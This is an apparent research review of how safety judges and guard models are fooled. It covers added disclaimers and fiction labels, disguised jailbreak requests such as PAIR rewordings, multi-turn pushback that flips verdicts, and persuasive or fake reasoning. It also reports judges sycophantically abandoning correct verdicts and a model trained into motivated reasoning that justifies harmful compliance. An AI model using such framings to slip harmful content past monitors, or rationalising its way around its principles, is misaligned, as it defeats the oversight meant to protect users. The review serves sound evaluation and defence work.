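Some additions that should have made harmful responses look better instead helped judges catch them. The disclaimer and the imitation of safety reasoning each led Claude Haiku to catch 10 harmful responses it had originally missed, and neither made it miss any new ones. The moralizing close, which calls the preceding information dangerous, led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 of the 23 it had missed. The flip rate doesn't count these improvements because it includes only verdicts that were originally right. One likely explanation is that a warning reminds the judge what to look for. If so, the judge is still relying on the response's description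 of itself and just happens to reach the right answer.

### Grading only the content

The general rubric included instructions to grade content rather than tone, and specifically to treat a response as unsafe if it starts by refusing and then supplies harmful detail. GPT-4o-mini still rated one in five such responses safe.

The other rubric, modeled on a benchmark called StrongREJECT, is shorter. Its instructions are to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to decide only whether the response contains specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. On the same model, it cut the flip rate for token refusals from 19.9% to 1.7%. With both rubrics, the judge reports whether the response refuses before reporting whether it is unsafe, so the order of the answers can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the focus on content, although the rubrics differ in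 several other ways.

The choice of rubric affects benchmark results even without any added text. GPT-4o-mini rated Vicuna-13B the safest of the four chatbots under the general rubric and the least safe under the content-only rubric. Neither ranking was stable when Zhou and colleagues resampled the data, because almost all the responses in this set, excluding refusals, were harmful by at least one measure.

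The language-model judges called 93% to 100% of those responses unsafe, which leaves little room to tell one chatbot from another.

The content-only rubric had one small measurable drawback. When a refusal ended with a lecture about how dangerous the topic was, GPT-4o-mini wrongly changed its verdict to "unsafe" 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the general rubric, though that difference could be chance. The larger worry is how such a rubric judges replies with a legitimate context, which this experiment couldn't measure because none of the replies in the harmful half of the data had one.

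### When the context is real

The phishing policy described earlier permits a realistic test email if the operator has the company's authorization on record. A judge that checks only whether a reply contains actionable content would call that email unsafe, since a thief could use it just as easily. It would make the same mistake with every exception that depends on who is asking or why.

*SameFact* (2026) shows that a single fact can change the correct verdict on an action. The benchmark covers AI agents that act through software tools, not chatbot responses. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which the agent is about to take exactly the same action and only one fact differs. In 75 of the pairs, that fact is whether an authorization record covers the action. A judge that looked only at the action would give both halves of a pair the same verdict, so it would get one of them wrong and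 have an accuracy of 50%.

A judge can get context from sources other than the response. *BARC-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge, with a rubric for each task that sets out the relevant permissions, evidence and consequences. The judge's verdicts matched the majority view of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts, though the reviewers saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Even so, the design suggests that judges should accept permissions from the policy or the operator's records and disregard any that appear only in the response, rather than ignore all context.

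### Small judges and one-word verdicts

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reports far higher flip rates. Gao used 596 responses from HarmBench, each labeled by the majority vote of three people. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and three small open chat models that could answer only "yes" or "no". Gao left the harmful text intact and added a refusal, irrelevant pleasantries, a statement of educational purpose, or a label presenting the text as dialogue from a novel.

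| Judge | Harmful responses caught before framing | Refusal | Pleasantries | Educational | Fictional | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 38.9% | 18.3% | 31.4% | 41.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 83.0% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

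The last column partly explains the gap between these figures and those of Zhou and colleagues. It counts a response if any of the four framings worked on it, so its rate is at least as high as that of the most effective single framing. The samples are also small. Qwen2.5-3B initially caught only 16 harmful responses, and a result of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%.

These judges also performed poorly without any misleading framing. Qwen2.5-3B already missed 94% of harmful responses, so its flip rate of 100% means its miss rate rose by only 6 points. Phi-3.5-mini's miss rate would rise more, from 35% to about 72%, if every harmful response came with whichever framing worked on it. Gao did not tune the rubric and acknowledges that its wording may have caused some of the misses.

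Model size probably matters as well, since all three chat models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. The one-word verdict, which rules out reasoning, is a weaker explanation because the chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested also answered without reasoning, and most of them performed well.

The pleasantries, which had nothing to do with safety, flipped 46.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts, compared with 59.6% for the educational and fictional framings. Much of the damage may therefore come from adding any text around the harmful content, and only the rest from the excuse. With Qwen2.5-3B, the fictional label did less damage than the pleasantries. The comparison is imperfect because the pleasantries were longer and appeared on both sides of the response.

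The fictional label barely changed the judgments of HarmBench's classifier, but it missed three times as many harmful responses when Eiras and colleagues rewrote them as stories. Labeling a passage as fiction seems to affect this classifier much less than writing the passage as fiction. Gao also found that someone with access to the classifier's weights could defeat it far more often than any of the readable framings did.

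Two people checked 80 of the flipped responses. They initially disagreed about five, but after settling those disagreements, they still counted all 80 as harmful. In two of the five, the opening refusal had misled one of the human checkers too.

### How accurate judges are before any framing

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on which responses it evaluates. HarmBench's classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, which used the data HarmBench's creators had assembled to validate it. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found the same classifier only 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests. They compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels, covering several kinds of attack and four chatbots, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

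Schwinn and colleagues collected labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged. People considered just 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or about 22%. For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the harmful and harmless responses, but drew both from this filtered set. The filter had removed most clear refusals, which any judge would get right, along with harmful responses that the first judge had missed. Much of the remaining text was harmless but looked harmful, so the study provides much more evidence about false alarms than about misses, and it does not show that the judges missed half of all harmful responses.

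Schwinn and colleagues labeled a response harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A content-only rubric requires actionable detail, so a judge could apply it correctly and still disagree with these labels.

Zhou and colleagues propose defending against framing by letting a panel of judges vote, which makes sense if each judge has different weaknesses. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Voting can't correct a weakness that the judges share.

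### Disguising the request instead of the response

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Gao, the judge receives the harmful request in plain words. A guard model in a deployed chatbot receives whatever the user typed, which may disguise the request. The disguise can also change what the chatbot writes, so a miss in this setting is not a flip, which requires the harmful content to stay the same.

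Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, tested guards under these conditions. They sent Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests in plain form and in three disguises: rewordings by PAIR, persuasive versions that misrepresent the purpose, and stories nested inside stories. A guard then read each disguised request with its response and could block the result. The table gives the share of final outputs that were still harmful:

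| Form of the request | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Reworded by PAIR | 64.9% | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| Persuasive | 35.1% | 28.4% | 17.3% |
| Nested fiction | 47.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which no added sentence could move in the other experiment, stopped only about half of the harmful responses to persuasive requests and slightly more than half of those to PAIR's rewordings. Fiction hardly troubled it. That may say more about this particular fiction than about stories in general. The nested stories came from a fixed, published template, which a guard can learn to recognize as an attack, whereas PAIR and the persuasive method compose new wording for each request.

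In this experiment, Llama Guard 3 read the disguised request when it acted as a filter and the plain request when it scored the final outputs. Cao and colleagues gave the scorer the plain request because they expected the disguised version to cause wrong verdicts. Their concern was justified, since the filter had let through roughly 83% of the responses to PAIR's rewordings that Llama Guard 3 called harmful as a scorer. A judge's score on a benchmark that supplies the plain request can therefore greatly overstate how well the judge would protect a live chatbot.

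*AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so its results also depend on the policy each tester writes. Zhou and colleagues gave it a short rubric about actionable content, while Cao and colleagues gave it 14 categories of hazard. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the smaller model applied several policies at once and got every label right for 43.6% of the texts. The test is hard, and even GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model, scored 43.2%. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

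Cao and colleagues' own method has the chatbot act as its own judge. Their trained model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, checks that summary against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. The check wrongly approved a harmful summary for 8% of PAIR's rewordings, 1.3% of the persuasive requests and 0.3% of the nested stories.

In one example from Cao and colleagues, a user asked how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, presenting the question as a riddle for a pirate character. The model planned a creative answer, and its safety check approved the plan, citing the hypothetical pirate theme and the plan's emphasis on positive uses of knowledge. The answer was rambling and useless to a saboteur, and Cao and colleagues consider the harm negligible, but the check had approved it after reading only the plan.

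## Judges challenged after giving a verdict

In the experiments described so far, the judge had the misleading material before it gave its verdict. A judge can also face objections afterwards. For instance, if a company lets users appeal when a filter blocks something, a user can tell the judge it was wrong and ask it to reconsider.

In *Jagged Judges*, Zhao, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how well verdicts survive such challenges, using nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges. Three of the six datasets concern safety: WildGuard (which shares its name with the guard model), AEGIS and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The others cover toxic language (ToxiGen), whether a person or an AI wrote a text (MAGE), and whether answers to political questions hedge or refuse (Paired Prompts).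 The political dataset has two rubrics, which brings the total to seven. The judges gave both a two-way verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a score from 1 to 5 for each rubric, making 14 judging tasks.

The researchers took 100 items from most datasets, mostly picking ones that judges were likely to be unsure about. The WildGuard items, for example, were responses that complied with requests written to hide their purpose. This selection makes verdicts look less stable than they would be on ordinary traffic.

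### Six kinds of pressure

In each test, the judge first gave a verdict under no pressure. To measure how often verdicts change for no good reason, Zhao and colleagues repeated the same question, added random characters that the judge was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments.

They then challenged the judge for ten turns, always in favor of the opposite verdict. The simplest challenge expressed doubt without giving a reason. The second offered a counterargument, and the third attributed one to an experienced content moderator. The fourth claimed that three independent reviewers had all reached the opposite verdict, and gave an argument from each. The fifth rotated through the other four.

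The last kind of pressure came from an adaptive persuader, a second language model that read the conversation so far and wrote each new message to attack the judge's latest reasoning. A change on the five-point scale counted only if the score moved by at least two points.

### How often verdicts changed

The meaningless alterations changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted pushback changed 25% to 71%, and the persuader changed 62% to 91%. These last two ranges match the averages for different tasks, not for different judges, although the paper presents them as applying to every model. The scripted range also matches only the results for challenges that claimed a consensus, on tasks with two possible verdicts. Some other scripted challenges changed far fewer verdicts.

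The persuader's figures are high partly because an item counted as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. By another of the paper's measures, judges had abandoned about half their verdicts by the tenth turn, which is probably closer to what a single persuader can achieve.

The table gives the share of verdicts that changed on the safety datasets, averaged over the nine judges:

| Dataset and scale | Doubt | Counterargument | Claimed expertise | Claimed consensus | Adaptive persuader |
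|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, two-way | 28.0% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard, five-point | 11.9% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 39.5% | 76.4% |
| AEGIS, two-way | 33.4% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 30.7% | 78.6% |
| AEGIS, five-point | 13.6% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 72.3% |
| HH-RLHF, two-way | 19.4% | 13.9% | 16.6% | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| HH-RLHF, five-point | 11.6% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 39.1% | 81.8% |

Repeated doubt changed more verdicts than a repeated counterargument in every row, even though it gave the judge nothing new to consider. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which adapts the same tests to models that read medical images, says a judge that yields to doubt is responding to the social fact of being questioned. Claiming expertise added at most 3.6 percentage points to the effect of a counterargument. Claiming consensus had a much larger effect on five-point scores, but it also supplied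 three arguments instead of one, so the claim of agreement may not explain the whole effect.

Some of these changes may be noise. On AEGIS's two-way task, a counterargument changed 20.7% of verdicts, and random characters alone changed 15.1%. The noise also varies greatly between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judges that rank chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed less than 0.25% of its verdicts when runs were repeated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

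Zhao and colleagues repeated the two-way WildGuard test on 100 randomly chosen items to measure the effect of choosing hard cases. The rate fell from 28.0% to 19.6% for scripted doubt and from 29.0% to 16.3% for scripted claims of consensus. The persuader did as well as before, at 70.3%. Choosing hard cases therefore explains part of the effect of scripted pressure but, at least on this task, none of the persuader's success.

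### Corrective and corrupting changes

A judge should change a wrong verdict. Zhao and colleagues call a change corrective if it moves towards the dataset's label and corrupting if it moves away. Across the five datasets with labels, 56% to 63% of changes under scripted pressure were corrupting, as were 70% of those under the persuader.

On a two-way task, the effect on accuracy follows directly. If w is the share of verdicts that change and c is the share of those changes that are corrupting, then:

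change in accuracy = w × (1 − 2c)

If a judge changes 30% of its verdicts and 60% of those changes are corrupting, it loses 18 correct verdicts in every 100 and gains 12, so its accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. If it changes half of its verdicts and 70% of those changes are corrupting, its accuracy falls by 20 points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judges' sycophancy, or tendency to go along with whoever is talking to them, overpowers accurate reassessment. But most of a judge's changes can be from correct to wrong even if it gives up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) challenged GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after they had judged which of two general answers was better. The judges abandoned 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their correct ones. Yet 64% of the changes were from correct to wrong, because 68%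 of the original verdicts had been correct.

Those judges may not have been weighing the arguments much. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favor regardless of the judge's verdict, so some challenges supported that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they moved away from the answer the challenge favored about as often as towards it. Being challenged seems to have led them to change their verdicts, whichever answer the challenger favored.

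Pressure clearly improved the judges' accuracy in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure that Zhao and colleagues could check. They say accuracy fell in the other 57, but in some of those it may not have changed. Two of the three improvements were on WildGuard's five-point task, when the judges faced a counterargument or a claimed expert.

### From unsafe to safe

For a safety judge, the most dangerous change is one from "unsafe" to "safe". The next table shows what share of all changes went in that direction, which on the five-point scale means towards a safer score.

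| Dataset and scale | Doubt | Counterargument | Claimed expertise | Claimed consensus | Adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, two-way | 54.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% | 77.2% | 60.6% |
| WildGuard, five-point | 74.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 60.6% | 69.8% |
| AEGIS, two-way | 45.5% | 31.2% | 19.4% | 62.3% | 44.6% |
| AEGIS, five-point | 62.3% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| HH-RLHF, two-way | 52.0% | 32.8% | 24.2% | 36.9% | 52.9% |
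| HH-RLHF, five-point | 87.5% | 96.4% | 91.7% | 60.8% | 65.3% |

Averaged over all kinds of pressure, 51% of the two-way changes on WildGuard went from unsafe to safe, compared with 41% on AEGIS and 39% on HH-RLHF. On the five-point scale, the averages were 77%, 63% and 78%, respectively.

Multiplying the figures in the two tables gives the share of all verdicts that moved towards safe. On WildGuard's two-way task, claimed consensus moved about 22% of all verdicts from unsafe to safe (29.0% × 77.2%), while claimed expertise moved fewer than 6%. On the five-point task, nearly every change under a counterargument went towards safe, but these changes made up only about 3% of verdicts.

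These figures include cases where the response was harmless and the judge was right to change its verdict, so they are not miss rates. After a counterargument on WildGuard's five-point task, 61.2% of verdict changes were corrections and 97.4% were towards safe. These two groups must overlap, so at least 60% of the changes towards safe corrected a false alarm.

The shares also depend on the judges' first verdicts. Suppose a judge calls 70 responses safe and 30 unsafe, then changes a fifth of each group. It will change 14 verdicts to unsafe and 6 to safe, even though it was equally likely to change either kind of verdict.

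### Why the two scales lean in opposite directions

Across the six datasets combined, two-way verdicts tended to become stricter under pressure and five-point scores tended to become more lenient. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the scales are partly responsible. A judge that has scored a response 4 ("substantially unsafe") can drop to 3 after accepting that a caveat helps, then to 2 after accepting another point. On a two-way scale, it can become more lenient only by switching from "unsafe" to "safe", which may be harder than switching from "safe" to "unsafe" after someone points out a problem.

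The timing of the changes fits this explanation. After one expression of doubt, judges had changed 14.0% of two-way verdicts but only 0.5% of five-point scores. By the tenth turn, they had changed 26.7% of the verdicts and 12.3% of the scores. With the persuader, the rates rose between the first and tenth turns from 30.5% to 54.5% for two-way verdicts and from 10.2% to 44.5% for five-point scores. A five-point safety score can therefore look steady after one challenge and still change considerably in a longer exchange.

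Some of the delay comes from the counting rule, since a drop from 4 to 3 doesn't count as a change. The researchers can't rule out that the arguments for one side were better. The lean towards strictness on two-way scales comes in large part from the political tasks, where 86% to 88% of changes went towards rating an answer as hedging or refusing. On the safety datasets, 49% to 61% of changes were towards a stricter verdict.

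### Reasoning on and off

Three of the nine judges reasoned before replying: Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average across all the tasks and kinds of pressure, compared with 42% to 70% for the six judges that ran without reasoning.

As with the guard models compared earlier, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because both Google models used reasoning and none of the OpenAI or Anthropic models did. Other differences can matter a lot, since GPT-5.2 kept 70% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept only 42%, although neither used reasoning.

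Grok-4.1 is the closest the study comes to a fair test, because it took part both with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of verdicts each version kept, averaged over the six kinds of pressure:

| Dataset | Two-way, with reasoning | Two-way, without | Five-point, with reasoning | Five-point, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.4% | 57.9% | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| AEGIS | 88.8% | 57.0% | 87.2% | 83.0% |
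| HH-RLHF | 81.2% | 53.0% | 82.8% | 48.2% |
| ToxiGen | 91.7% | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| MAGE | 52.3% | 63.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The reasoning version was steadier on every safety task, often by a wide margin. It was less steady on MAGE, perhaps because a judge telling AI writing from human writing has only stylistic clues to reason about. It also changed more of its verdicts on plain repetition, when nobody challenged it (11.7%, compared with 3.1% for the other version). The two versions may also differ in training, so even this pair doesn't establish whether reasoning makes a judge steadier.

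Studies of factual questions have found similar results. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine reasoning models through eight rounds of pushback in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning. But their results ranged from 30 abandoned answers for GPT-OSS to 347 for Claude 4.5, so a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee stability.

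The same researchers ran a cleaner test in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), switching reasoning on and off in a single model, Qwen3-32B. On general-knowledge questions, it abandoned correct answers under pressure 12.0% of the time with reasoning and 30.1% without. On a harder set, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%.

In about half of the cases where the reasoning version first gave in to a challenge, its chain of thought still reached the correct answer, and only the final answer changed. In a safety judge, this would be the under-enforcement that Wang and colleagues describe. When the researchers made the model rewrite its answer to match its chain of thought, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the first set and 1.7 on the second. They attribute the drop to the chain of thought already containing both the challenger's answer and the correct one.

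### What this means for a judge that reads once

Most judges in use today read a response, give a verdict and never receive an objection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the tests with meaningless alterations are the most relevant part of the study for such judges. The tests with challenges apply directly to appeals and to any system in which a judge discusses its verdict with another model.

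These tests provide much less evidence about a harmful response that contains its own defence. The challenger knew the judge's verdict and argued for the opposite, whichever that was. Someone writing a harmful response has to guess what the judge will object to, and always wants the same verdict. The test that swapped two opposing arguments showed the judge both from the start, but it measured the effect of their order, not whether the arguments themselves changed the verdict.

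Arguments also seem to be more persuasive when presented as a follow-up. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions, each with its reasoning. They either presented the rival answer as a user's objection to the model's own answer, or showed the model both answers together and asked it to choose.

All of the eight models except GPT-4o-mini accepted the rival answer more often when it came as an objection than when they compared the two answers side by side. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80.3% of its correct answers to an objection but only 43.4% in the side-by-side test. Rates of change under pushback therefore probably overstate how often the same argument would succeed in a single reading. But even in the side-by-side test, the most resistant model, GPT-4.1, gave up 13.4% of its correct answers. Arguments placed inside a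 response need to be tested separately.

### Disagreement within a panel

The same study found a simple way to identify fragile verdicts before anyone challenges them. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the nine judges initially agreed on each item. Verdicts tended to change more often on items with smaller initial majorities. The rank correlation had an average strength of 0.59, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (one ranking exactly predicts the other). Its direction was the same in all 84 combinations of task and pressure.

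Asking one judge the same question repeatedly predicted changes in verdict less well (0.42), as did swapping the order of the arguments (0.37). The panel consisted of the same nine judges whose changes it was predicting, so a panel might be less informative about a judge outside it. Dutta and Moharir saw a similar pattern with only two judges. When the judges initially disagreed, 75% of verdicts changed under challenge, compared with 43% when they agreed, but they disagreed on only 17 pairs of answers.

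Panels probably disagree most where the right verdict is unclear. On WildGuard's two-way task, a claim of consensus changed 37.0% of verdicts when human labelers had split and 26.6% when they had been unanimous. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognized explicit harm, such as violence, better than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A split panel may therefore be a reason to clarify the policy as well as recheck the response.

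Schwinn and colleagues found that a unanimous panel can still be wrong, and *JuryProbe* (2026) raises the same concern about factual errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines disagreement with other warning signs, including sensitivity to small changes in the input, into a score that detects some errors even when the panel largely agreed.

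## Judges persuaded by arguments and reasoning supplied with an answer

A model can defend its response in the response itself or in the chain of thought that led to it, if the judge can read that. In both cases the judge reads the defence before giving a verdict. Most experiments on this use mathematics or factual questions, so they measure whether judges accept wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

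### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Persuasion can be separated from content in mathematics, but usually not in safety. A stated teaching purpose may be relevant to a safety verdict, but a wrong solution stays wrong whatever its author writes about it, so a judge has no good reason to raise its score for added praise or pleading.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took up to 100 questions from each of six sets of maths problems and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. People checked that each solution still followed a traceable line of reasoning. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, first as they stood and then with one of seven kinds of persuasive sentence added. The table covers four of these judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), which gives 24 combinations of judge and problem set:

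| Technique | What the added sentence does | Combinations where the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge approved similar work before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Mentions the author's effort and hopes for a fair return | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Links approval to the judge's role as a logical evaluator | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims an expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
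| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues average only the cases where the score rose, which makes pity look mildly effective (+0.9%), although it lowered scores more often than it raised them. Reciprocity is perhaps the clearest case of persuasion. Mentioning the author's effort raised the score in all but one combination, even though effort, unlike real approval from an expert, is no evidence that a solution is right.

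The effects are small, though. A 3.2% rise on a typical score of 3.5 is about 0.1 points, and the largest rise for any combination was 8%, from GPT-3.5. The baseline was also the solution alone, without a neutral sentence added, so some of the change may come from adding any text at all, as seemed to happen with Gao's small judges.

Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was persuaded more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. Still, the detailed scores are less worrying than the paper's conclusion that every judge is vulnerable. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters gave higher scores in 40 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and the 72-billion version did so in 30. GPT-4o did so in only 14, and the scores it gave fell by 0.7% on average. Claiming that most people agreed lowered GPT-4o's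 scores on all six problem sets, perhaps because the claim served as a warning sign.

Combining techniques had a much bigger effect. On one problem set, the smaller Qwen judge raised its score by 1.6% for the consistency appeal, 0.7% for the identity appeal, and 6.3% for the two together. When this judge compared two solutions, adding the consistency appeal to one of them raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%, almost entirely because fewer comparisons ended in ties.

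Hwang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same judge. Telling it to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the score inflation worse, because the judge used the persuasive language in its own justification. This suggests that reasoning judges may have the same weakness, although this judge was an ordinary chat model told to reason, not one trained to do it.

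### Text that only looks like reasoning

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models trained to reason and seven ordinary ones. Each model judged which of two answers was better. Four of the eight datasets had factual answers, in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The other four, which the researchers treat as subjective, consisted of preferred and rejected responses.

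In the first test, the researchers put a few words between the two answers, of the sort people use when they pause or reconsider. The words contained no argument. These are the results, averaged over three versions of the wording:

| Judges and task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy with the words | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, preference | 73.8% | 66.4% | 80.3% |
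| Reasoning, preference | 68.8% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary, factual | 86.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning, factual | 81.5% | 78.9% | 83.8% |

Ordinary models changed fewer verdicts than reasoning models, so Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust, but they also lost slightly more accuracy. The extra changes made by the reasoning judges must therefore have included many corrections, which looks more like chance than persuasion. The judges ran with some randomness, and the comparison has no baseline for how often verdicts change by chance. Grok-4.1's reasoning version also changed more verdicts on plain repetition. The wrong answer always came second, so the added words may have drawn judges towards whichever answer followed them.

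The second test placed real arguments for the wrong answer after both options, which appeared in random order. Some were brief appeals to experts or common opinion, some were false arguments in several steps, and some were false arguments that included a feigned change of mind. The brief appeals generally misled the judges most.

On chemistry, the ordinary judges were right 39% to 43% of the time, depending on the kind of argument, and the reasoning judges were right 55% to 59% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary judges followed the false argument more often than not. On Truthy-DPO, one of the preference datasets, the ordinary judges did as well as the reasoning judges or better, with a gap of no more than five points. The paper's distinction between factual and subjective tasks is unclear here, because it describes Truthy-DPO as pairs of responses evaluated for factual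 accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought show how a brief appeal can influence a judge's reasoning. In one case, an added sentence falsely claimed that experts preferred one of two replies. The judge repeated the claim, wrote that it needed to reason the question through, and then argued for that reply. It ended by suggesting why experts would probably prefer it.

Wang and colleagues also tried warning judges about superficial reasoning and instructing them to reflect on their own reasoning. On chemistry, the warning raised the reasoning judges' accuracy by 4 to 9 points across the two tests. On Truthy-DPO, its effect ranged from a 5-point loss to a 4-point gain. Wang and colleagues report that self-reflection lowered reasoning judges' accuracy on Truthy-DPO by as much as 8 points, but that fall comes entirely from o1-mini, which dropped from 99% to 20%, while the average of the other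 nine hardly changed. Most judges scored about two thirds on that test, so o1-mini's 99% suggests that it may just have been picking the first answer, which was always the correct one.

### Reasoning that really produced the answer

These arguments were deliberately false, but a judge that can read another model's chain of thought will more often see honest mistakes. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges a question and an answer, either alone or with the reasoning behind it. The judges had to give a verdict without any reasoning of their own.

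On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23% correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, answered 46%. The table shows what share of each model's wrong answers the judges accepted, calculated from the paper's totals:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's errors, answer only | Qwen3-8B's errors, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's errors, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's errors, with reasoning |
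|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning written by the weaker model misled the weak judge but helped two of the strong ones. Some of that improvement came simply from stricter judging. Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the correct ones, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

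DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suspect that its chains of reasoning look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. A judge that does well with a weak model's reasoning may therefore do badly with a strong model's, and a company that tests its judge only on weak models won't detect this problem.

Tu and colleagues also showed that judges respond to how well the reasoning reads, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains without changing the answers. Putting the statements at the beginning lowered the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, while putting them at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. Inserting false statements instead had a less consistent effect.

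### Motivated reasoning

In psychology, motivated reasoning means working towards a conclusion one already wants by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that training can lead a language model to reason this way, even when it isn't rewarded for persuading anyone.

They trained Llama-3-8B in five separate settings. One rewarded the model for complying with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The other four rewarded it for favoring a particular kind of choice, such as a safe option over a risky one or a reward now over a larger one later. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones served as examples of what to do and what to avoid.

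Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models new prompts along with a constitution, a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior. As training progressed, the models broke the constitution more often and their reasoning became more strained. One model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and help fight racism. In a milder case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward, arguing in part that the user might not need the money in a year.

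In examples like these, the model reinterprets each principle until it fits the choice that training has taught it to make, so the principles don't cause the choice. This is close to the stretched exception in the phishing example, except that here the model inclined to respond does the stretching.

The set-up may explain part of this. In the four settings about choices, Howe and Carroll instructed the models to say what they believed was right before going through the constitution, which encourages them to justify a decision they have already made. When told simply to follow the constitution rigorously, the models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still declined over training.

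Motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a chatbot writes that a phishing email is acceptable because the user trains staff. If that thought led it to write the email, the reasoning is faithful, but it may still be motivated, because the chatbot accepted a convenient excuse and ignored the missing record. If the chatbot wrote the email for some other reason and added the excuse for show, the reasoning is unfaithful. Either kind of reasoning could mislead a judge, so proving that a model's reasoning is faithful would not make it safe to rely on.

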